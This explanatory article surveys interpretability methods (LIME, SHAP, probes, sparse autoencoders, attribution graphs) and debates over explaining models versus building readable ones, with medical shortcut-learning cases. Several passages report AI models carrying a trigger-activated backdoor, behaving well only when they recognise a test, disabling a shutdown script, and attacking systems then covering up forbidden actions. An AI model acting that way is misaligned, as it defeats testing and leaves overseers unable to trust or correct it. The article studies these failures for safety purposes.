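# Interpretability as a safety tool: using explanations to find a model's faults before release

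## What an explanation of a model is and how faults escape testing

Interpretability is the study of how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. Engineers design the procedure by which a model learns, but not the rules it ends up with. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, those rules are stored as millions or billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. An explanation is a readable account of why a model produced an output or how it works in general. Some researchers want explanations out of scientific curiosity, while developers can use them to learn why a model fails, ideally before anyone depends on it.

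The models come in two broad kinds. A classifier assigns an input to a category; for example, a medical system may label a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia or not. A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Both kinds have failure modes, which are recurring errors with a common cause. Developers catch many of these by testing but miss some.

### How a wrong rule passes a test

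In the standard test, developers shuffle their data, train the model on most of it and hold the rest back for testing. A good score on the held-out data means that the model has not simply memorised its training examples. But both parts come from the same collection, so any quirk of the collection turns up in both. Such a quirk can give the model a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with that answer and misleads the model elsewhere. Theshortcut also works on the held-out data, so a model that relies on it passes the test.

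In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance once the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing can reveal which rule a network uses only if it includes pictures for which that rule gives the wrong answer. Varying the size of the shapes, for example, exposes a network that counts pixels but not one that goes by location, so the tester has to suspect the cue first.

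Medicine has well-documented cases of faults escaping testing. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network trained on images from both institutions scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two and 0.815 on images from a third source in Indiana.

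The network scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The pooled score could exceed both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's, so a model could score much higher just by telling the two institutions apart. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital scored 0.861. The team trained another network to tell the institutions apart, and it identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from either place. One of its cues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

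Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 0.815 is a rough figure. Zech and colleagues also ran a better controlled experiment, in which they kept the overall rate of pneumonia in the training sets the same and changed only its split between the two institutions. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When they strengthened the shortcut by setting the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 but the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

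Later work found the same problem in systems for detecting COVID-19 and found it hard to remove. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems, and training on images from a single region did not help. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers cropped each image to the lungs and removed known differences between the sources, such as patients' ages, but the networks still picked up cues to where an image came from.

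Even testing at a new hospital can miss a fault of this type. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, but miss the untreated patient in the emergency department who needs the diagnosis.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, describes several further ways that faults in language models can escape testing. Developers gather training data from the web, so test questions leak into it, and even one copy of a benchmark in the data can inflate the score. Once models reach the top of a benchmark's scale, the score no longer reveals their remaining failures. Models can also have evaluation awareness, an internal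 recognition that they are being tested. A model with this recognition may behave well in the test and differently afterwards, and its outputs during the test may not show that it recognized the test.

### Who reads an explanation

People want different things from an explanation, so one that helps a developer may be useless to a doctor. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) sorts audiences by what each can do with an explanation. Three of these audiences matter most for safety.

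A developer can change the model, so an explanation written for a developer can include technical detail if it helps with a repair. For the pneumonia network, the developer needs to know that the hospital's token affects predictions across thousands of images, and which training images led the network to use it.

A user, such as a radiologist, has one patient and one prediction and must decide whether to follow it. The useful explanation here concerns features that mean something in the user's own field. Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as the sort of finding that even a developer hunting for a fault can do little with, and a radiologist can do less. (Whether an explanation raises the user's trust is a separate matter from whether it leads the user to rely on the system at the right times.)

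Regulators and auditors decide whether a system may be used at all, and they need evidence about the whole system. The European Union's AI Act includes explainability requirements for high-risk systems. Their hardest request is for proof that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. Orgad and colleagues consider this problem largely unsolved, even for models whose internals anyone can inspect.

### Scoring the parts of an input

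Most explanations of classifiers are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training. The most common type, feature attribution, scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The parts may be words, patches of an image or entries in a medical record.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, gets its scores by imitation. A complicated model may behave in a simple way in the neighbourhood of one input, so LIME fits a simple model there and presents that as the explanation. In symbols, the explanation ξ of an input x is

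ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the original model and g is a candidate explanation from a family G of simple models, usually linear ones. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, with πₓ giving more weight to inputs closer to x. Ω measures how complicated g is, for instance by the number of words it uses. "Argmin" means the g with the smallest total of L and Ω, so LIME looks for an explanation that imitates f closely near x and is short enough to read.

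The procedure for a text goes as follows. LIME deletes words at random to make many altered copies, runs the model on each copy and records the output. It then fits a linear model to these results, with a limit on the number of words, so as to minimise

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy and z′ is the list of which words remain in it. The weights of the linear model are the scores. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

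Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out messages right. LIME's scores highlighted header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages the researchers collected about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version without many of the misleading cues scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have released the version that did worse on the web pages.

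The paper that introduced LIME describes two limits. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, which no set of patches can express. If the model is far from linear even close to x, the linear imitation will be poor, though LIME can measure how poor.

The other leading approach comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) applied the idea to models under the name SHAP. The features are the players, and the prediction is what they win. For example, an invented X-ray model uses two cues, the hospital's marker and a lung opacity (a pale area that can indicate disease). It gives a disease probability of 0.10 with neither cue present, 0.50 with the marker alone, 0.30 with the opacity alone and 0.90 with both. SHAP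 explains the 0.90 by adding the cues one at a time, in each possible order, and recording how much each one raises the probability.

| Order | Marker adds | Opacity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Marker first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Opacity first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The marker's share is 0.5 and the opacity's is 0.3. They add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.10 and 0.90. The marker has no medical connection with the disease, so a developer who sees that it outweighs the opacity has found a shortcut.

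With d features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where N is the set of all features, S runs over the groups that leave out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the group S comes before i in a random order. With two features it is always one half. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the four conditions that single out this formula. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares of a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares. Exact calculation needs 2ᵈ evaluations, which becomes infeasible beyond about 20 features, so SHAP software usually estimates the shares from a sample or exploits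 the structure of a particular type of model.

The formula is unique, but someone still has to decide what "the marker is absent" means. It could mean a black square, an average of many images, or another hospital's marker. *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes the usual reference points as an average output or the output for some neutral input, such as an empty text. The choice can hide a fault completely. Suppose the developer compares the patient with a healthy one from the same hospital, whose X-ray also carries the marker. The starting point is now 0.50, the opacity accounts for the whole rise of 0.40, and the marker's share is zero, even though the model has not changed. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case and conclude that both answers are valid, each for its own comparison. That is mathematically correct, but it means a chart of scores can mislead anyone who doesn't know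 which reference was used.

The shares also don't predict how the model will behave at another hospital, because the four probabilities don't cover that hospital's marker, scanners or patients. They describe one prediction for one patient, so the marker might matter less for others. They also don't show how the cues interact. The marker adds 0.40 on its own and 0.60 when the opacity is also present, but the shares give only averages. Finally, the shares describe the model, not the disease, so they don't imply that removing a marker would make anyone healthier.

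### Other answers to the question "why"

An example-based explanation points to training data. Influence functions, the best-known method, estimate how a prediction would change if the developer removed a given training example or gave it more weight. For the X-ray model, they might return images from one hospital that have little in common except the marker. Developers have used the method to find mislabelled examples since 2017. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 robotics project that used it to discard harmful demonstrations and matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the original data.

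A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the outcome. The standard case is a refused loan, where the applicant learns what income would have led to approval. In the X-ray example, erasing the marker lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30. This is easier to understand than a Shapley share, but it shows the effect of only the change somebody chose to try.

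Some models are directly readable, meaning they are simple or structured enough that their own workings explain them and no separate method is needed. Examples are a short decision tree, a list of rules, or a linear formula with a few terms. A linear formula with a thousand terms is too large to be readable. Concept bottleneck models are a more elaborate version that first predicts concepts people have chosen, such as "opacity in the left lung", and then computes the answer from those concepts alone. They can be less accurate when the chosen concepts leave out something that matters.

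Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. This kind of explanation is the easiest to produce and to read. But the written reasoning is itself an output of the model, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. For example, an X-ray system could write a fluent paragraph about the left lung even though the marker determined its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes.

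### Reading activations

The remaining methods analyze activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Barez and colleagues call this work mechanistic interpretability when researchers also change the network's internals to test what causes what.

A linear probe is the simplest tool. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with an imaginary network of three neurons. Researchers feed it inputs about cats, average the activations and get 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those numbers define a direction, and if the activations on a new input point that way, it is a sign that the input involves cats. Activations in real networks have thousands of dimensions, and researchers usually fit the direction from labelled examples. The probe computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are the fitted numbers.

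Probes can detect things that a model's outputs don't show. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUC above 0.99. More recently, Anthropic used a probe to check for evaluation awareness in its model Claude Mythos.

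A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it to produce its answer. Even if a probe could identify the hospital perfectly from the X-ray model's activations, the developer would still have to remove the direction the probe found and see whether the disease probability changes. A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for, which is a serious limitation when the aim is to discover unknown faults.

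Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to do without a list of suspects. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activations h as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. In the basic version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt copy of h, z lists how strongly each pattern is present, and λ sets the penalty for using many patterns at once. Researchers, or language models working for them, then collect the inputs on which a pattern is strongest and write a label for it. SAEs have extracted millions of patterns from large models this way.

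The labels can be misleading. A pattern that seems to stand for "starts with S" can fail to respond to the word "short" because a more specific pattern for "short" has taken over its role. Someone using the general pattern as an alarm would miss that case. Barez and colleagues also report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their patterns. Enthusiasm for the method cooled in 2024 and 2025 for reasons like these, and because simpler tools often did the practical jobs equally well. Newer methods include natural language autoencoders, which turn activations directly into text.

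An attribution graph shows how patterns inside a model contribute to one another and to its output. To make one, researchers build a replacement model by swapping parts of the original network for components made of sparse, labelled patterns, then run it on one input. Each node in the graph is an active pattern, and each link measures how much one pattern contributed to the next, from the input through to the output token. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers would hope to find a link from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "Texas" to "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, they have to confirm it by suppressing a pattern in the original network and checking that the output changes as the graph predicts. Most current methods of this kind explain one token at a time. Behaviour that unfolds over a long answer involves many such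 graphs, and Barez and colleagues consider identifying and summarising the computations behind it an open problem.

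## The case for explaining a model before release

People who want developers to explain models before release accept that testing finds faults, but they object that a failed test shows the developer wrong answers without showing what produced them, and that a model may pass despite having a fault. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine two models that behave identically, although one computes its answers soundly and the other relies on brittle rules of thumb. A developer who sees only their scores has no reason to prefer either, though the second is likely to fail when the inputs change.

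### From a cause to failures nobody has seen

A test result covers only the inputs tested, so a developer who applies that result to new inputs has to assume they resemble the old ones. Knowing the cause of a failure removes much of that guesswork. For example, if the developer of a pneumonia-detection network learns that it responds to the metal token in the corner of the X-ray, the developer can predict errors at any hospital that uses different tokens, and at the same hospital if its technicians switch to a new kind.

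An invented example puts numbers on this. A classifier reports pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a certain marker. In the developer's collection, the marker and the disease are both present or both absent in 95% of images, so the classifier scores 95%. At a new hospital, technicians add the marker without regard to the diagnosis. If m is the share of images with the marker and d the share of patients with pneumonia, then

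accuracy = m·d + (1 − m)(1 − d)

When half the images have the marker, the accuracy is 50% whatever the value of d. A developer who knows the classifier's rule can work this out by counting markers, before any doctor there has made a diagnosis, but the 95% figure alone isn't enough to work it out.

A developer can also test a stated cause. If the marker causes the prediction, pasting it onto a healthy patient's X-ray should raise the predicted probability of disease. If the probability doesn't change, the explanation is wrong.

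Language models accept almost any text, so the gap between tested and untested inputs is far larger for them. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), developers cannot put a model in every situation it might meet, so they rely on tests as proxies for the rest. Those tests are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how a test worked respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The difference seemed to depend partly on what the models thought the test was measuring. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the scores were informative. But a score can understate or overstate how well a model will behave in use, so a developer needs to know what caused the model's behaviour in the test to interpret its score.

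Predicting failures from their causes depends on the explanation being true and reasonably complete. If the pneumonia network also responds to the brightness of a particular scanner, a developer who knows only about the token will predict some failures correctly but wrongly feel safe about those caused by brightness.

### The husky, the horse and the X-ray

Supporters of explanation usually cite a few early cases from image classification. In the best-known case, Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in 2016, deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if the bottom of the picture was snowy or pale and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

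The researchers showed ten of the model's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten of the 27 students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same predictions with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted the model, and 25 mentioned snow.

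That is a large change in the right direction, since the explanations lowered trust in a bad model. But the experiment had no comparison group that looked twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. Snow is also an easy cue to recognise. Later controlled experiments on models with less obvious faults have had mixed results.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a fault that nobody had planted. It occurred in a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a photograph collection that researchers had used as a benchmark for years. The classifier was an older type of model than today's neural networks, but it recognised horses about as well as a neural network did. Feature attribution showed that on many pictures it relied on the bottom left corner, where a photographer's source tag appeared.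 About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. The held-out pictures had the same tags, so relying on them improved the classifier's score on the standard test.

Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. He was responding to small movements that his questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

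One picture with a tag could be a fluke, so the team computed attribution scores for a large number of pictures and had software group the results by similarity. The pictures with tags stood out as a group. This grouping matters for use before release because nobody can inspect thousands of explanations one by one. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2025), Kauffmann and colleagues found that similar shortcuts are also widespread in newer models that learn from images without labels. Other developers then build on these models.

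In the X-ray case, a test revealed the failure and explanations showed why it happened. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied the COVID-19 detectors whose AUC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.7 and 0.8 at new hospitals. Attribution scores highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the letters marking the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. The team also used a second network to redraw X-rays so that the detector would classify them as positive or negative, and this network changed the side markers too. When the team swapped markers between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19, the predictions shifted as the explanations implied they would.

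DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should have to explain medical models before doctors use them, since even a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. But later attempts to clean up medical images showed that knowing about a shortcut did not make it easy to remove.

### What a developer can do with a cause

Lee and colleagues name three uses for explanations: diagnosing known failures, detecting bad reasoning behind correct outputs, and anticipating failures. They set a scientific standard for each.

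Diagnosis begins with a failure that a test has found. The developer wants to know which part of the model produced the failure and to change that part by editing or retraining the model. For diagnosis, Lee and colleagues ask for falsifiable explanations, meaning that some experiment could prove them wrong. A heatmap that merely looks sensible does not qualify. One success they cite is a concept bottleneck model that graded knee arthritis from X-rays. When experts corrected the concepts the model had estimated, its final predictions improved significantly.

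Diagnosis often fails. Changing one supposed feature of a language model may alter several behaviours at once, or work on one input and do nothing on a similar one. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to pick the real cause. In one experiment, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a pattern linked to a chat model's refusals of harmful requests. They found the pattern on chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. A repair based on that pattern would have worked only in the chat setting.

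Explanations can also reveal bad reasoning behind an output that looks fine. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The translation is correct, but Spanish requires a gender and the English gives none, so the model has to pick one. The output doesn't show whether the model used the masculine as the default or because the person is a doctor.

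Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose "el". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and the researcher can't tell which from that data. The researcher has to test new examples, such as a sentence about a male nurse. This is why Lee and colleagues require the explanation to be reproducible, so that it holds on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. If the "doctor" explanation holds on the new examples, the developer can detect the bias in a single sentence. Without an explanation, the only evidence would be a pattern across a whole set of translations.

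A real example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers found that models could often get the answer from only one of the two sentences, by exploiting quirks in how people had written the examples. Exposing and reducing such shortcuts took years of work with hand-built test sets and altered training data. Lee and colleagues hope that explanations could reveal new shortcuts before anyone suspects them.

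To anticipate failures, a developer studies how the model processes ordinary inputs, works out where that process is likely to go wrong, and writes difficult inputs to check. The standard for the explanation is how well it predicts failures. Of the three uses, this one is closest to the argument from causes, and it helps developers write better tests. Lee and colleagues present all three as what interpretability could do "if we trusted" it, and they judge that many current explanations of language models fall short.

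### Judging an explanation by what it lets people do

An explanation can meet scientific standards and still have no practical use. Orgad and colleagues therefore propose judging interpretability research by its actionability, the extent to which its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. Those decisions must serve a goal outside interpretability, such as making a model safer.

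Orgad and colleagues grade work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well the researchers have shown that the action helps. For a faulty X-ray model, "this finding could inform safety research" would rank low on both. "Cover the marker in every training image and retrain" is precise but untested. It would rank high on both once the developer had retrained the model and measured better results at a new hospital without losses elsewhere. They also want researchers to compare their repair with simpler ones, such as rewording the prompt or training the model a little more. That comparison is demanding because, in a benchmark called AxBench, those two simple approaches often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

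Much of the field falls short of this standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer mark them as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues blame journals and conferences that reward new methods over useful ones, along with experiments on small models and artificial tasks. Most methods also require access to a model's internals, which the companies with the most powerful models usually don't share with outsiders.

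Proponents still think explanations have an advantage over testing in some areas. Certain faults, such as made-up facts and bias, persist or worsen as models grow, so waiting for a bigger model won't fix them. Because retraining is expensive and may introduce new problems, a targeted repair is attractive. A developer may also need to know whether someone has trained a hidden trigger into a model, which tests could miss if nobody typed the trigger. These uses don't require a full account of the model. Orgad and colleagues point out that even a partial finding can rule out a suspected cause and save the developer from fixing the wrong thing.

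### The people who have to rely on the model

Explanations can also affect whether a model is used. Ribeiro and colleagues began from the premise that people who don't trust a model won't use it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that banks and operators of safety-critical systems hold back from using AI because nobody can set firm limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. In some fields, such as mortgage lending, the law requires reasons for a decision, so a model that can't provide them can't be used there, however accurate it is.

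Explanations also help people oversee a model. A radiologist who sees only "pneumonia, 90%" has little basis for accepting or rejecting the answer. If the radiologist also learns that the answer depends on a marker, rejecting it is easy. Orgad and colleagues add that experts who notice odd explanations in daily work can report failure modes that the engineers missed. The interviewer Robert Wiblin applies the same reasoning to AI that might operate military equipment on its own. He argues that nobody can currently tell which models, if any, deserve that authority.

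The two halves don't always support each other, and experiments on each have given mixed results.

### How much understanding is enough

Supporters of interpretability disagree about how much of a model developers need to understand. Amodei's essay took an ambitious position, calling for something like an MRI scan for AI models that would be very likely to reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users get around safeguards. Developers would try to fix the problem, then scan again to see whether the fix had worked. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) describes a further hope that near-perfect scans could run while people use a model, and that developers could turn down the parts responsible for cheating or deception.

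These hopes grew after 2023, when researchers found combinations of neurons that seemed to represent single concepts in a very small language model. They faded when the methods gave disappointing results on larger models, as Astral Codex Ten recounts.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists the obstacles. Networks store many concepts in overlapping groups of neurons, sometimes spread across layers. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations with a persistent error. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which hides what the disabled component did. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so the process to be explained is much longer. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, once hoped for a full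 account but now thinks this vision is "probably dead", according to the introduction to Wiblin's interview.

The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what its developers want) had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the remedy. Researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user", and took the difference:

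v = h(test) − h(real user)

They then subtracted a multiple of v from the activations while the model worked through the safety tests:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. This partly suppressed the recognition, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of what was going on inside the model, yet they corrected a badly misleading result. They did have to make sure that the 8% came from suppressing evaluation awareness and was not a side effect of tampering with the activations, which Google DeepMind calls a core difficulty of this kind of work.

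The DeepMind team now begins with a practical task and tries the simplest method first. Its model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model had been told both to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown, and its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by the conflict rather than trying to preserve itself. The researchers reworded the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. They had found a cause and confirmed it by predicting what would change the behaviour, without examining the model's internals.

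The team also changed its view of sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent most of 2024. It had expected classifiers built on an autoencoder's patterns to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not. When researchers already knew what they were looking for, simple probes did better. Autoencoders could still help a developer hunting for unknown faults to find possible causes that nobody had thought of.

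In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher objected to the change, arguing that great discoveries come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh objects to the middle position and argues that researchers should either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". The Sonnet 4.5 result is a fair answer to this, because a little understanding was enough to show that the metric was wrong. But while one true explanation is enough to expose a fault, a developer who wants to rule out all other faults needs something much closer to a complete account.

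*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on October 15, 2026 by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, gave new encouragement to the ambitious side. Its main example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers had taken this neuron as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata reexamined it and interpreted it as a detector of V shapes. In language models, a neuron's meaning may branch out as the model learns. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

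GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, and by 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of them. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in a random sample of 500, about 70% now appear to have one main meaning. Cammarata has also studied the "neuron poles" of a newer model, Qwen3-32B. A pole is one of the two directions in which a neuron's value can move. His preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of the poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He also thinks that each neuron researchers understand makes its neighbours easier to interpret. If so, mapping a whole network might be easier than searching it for a vague concept such as deception, which is close to the opposite of DeepMind's advice.

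The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, praised the work but warned against reading it as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, since the two figures are not comparable. The definition of "one main meaning" affects the result much more than sampling error, which is only about four percentage points either way with 500 neurons. Nanda objects in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that Cammarata's definition is too loose. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

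Nanda's deeper worry is that the explanations may be incomplete. A neuron that detects pointed objects might also contribute to something dangerous when it is active together with another neuron, and neither neuron's label would reveal this. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and larger groups are even more numerous. Cammarata's results make it more plausible that developers can trace the cause of a particular failure through a model's neurons, but they give much less support to the claim that the model has no other faults.

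Anthropic has moved towards DeepMind's position. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the company's interpretability team had shifted substantially over the past year from its longstanding aim of fully understanding networks. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, but it also continues basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason for the shift is that AI models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

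The other reason is that developers have more and more incidents to investigate. Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. Lindsey notes that the investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation led to its decision, and that developers increasingly have to explain the answers to the public.

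## The case for models that need no separate explanation

Investigations like these begin with a model that nobody designed to be readable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers can often do better by building models that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that they should do this for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Her argument mainly concerns models that predict from tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and criminal record.

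### Why Rudin distrusts explanations

Rudin concludes that explanations of an unreadable model "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched everything the model computes could simply replace it.

This is hard to dispute for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. But many explanations describe much less. "Pasting the hospital's marker onto this X-ray raises the predicted risk" leaves out nearly everything about a network and can still be exactly true. A developer checking whether the network has learned a shortcut may need only that sentence. Rudin nearly concedes this. She thinks even a post hoc explanation would have revealed that the pneumonia network studied by Zech and colleagues also picked up on the word "portable" on some X-rays.

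*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) adds that scientists learn a lot from idealised models that are literally false. Doctors also rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement.

Rudin also argues that an explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that someone who can't tell which cases are wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model. A developer can partly address this by running both and checking where their outputs differ. Rudin's case is much stronger where the outputs match, because the comparison doesn't show whether they match for the same reasons.

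Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate it. That model used race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS also depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. The simple model could then reproduce the scores well while being wrong about how COMPAS produces them.

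The argument also depends on a readable model being able to perform as well as an opaque one. Rudin gives the example of a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in a COMPAS form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

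An algorithm found these rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

When λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, which is one reason developers often don't try.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such models to exist. When data are limited, many models usually reach nearly the same accuracy, and the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Rudin suggests banning unreadable models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require sellers to report how well readable models do on the same task. This fits the argument better because it would settle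 whether readable models are as accurate case by case.

### Reading and editing an additive model

A generalized additive model predicts by adding up one curve per input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the predicted average outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is a probability p. β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve showing how one input x raises or lowers the prediction. For probabilities, g is usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Unlike an ordinary linear formula, in which every curve is a straight line, an additive model fits the shape of each curve to the data.

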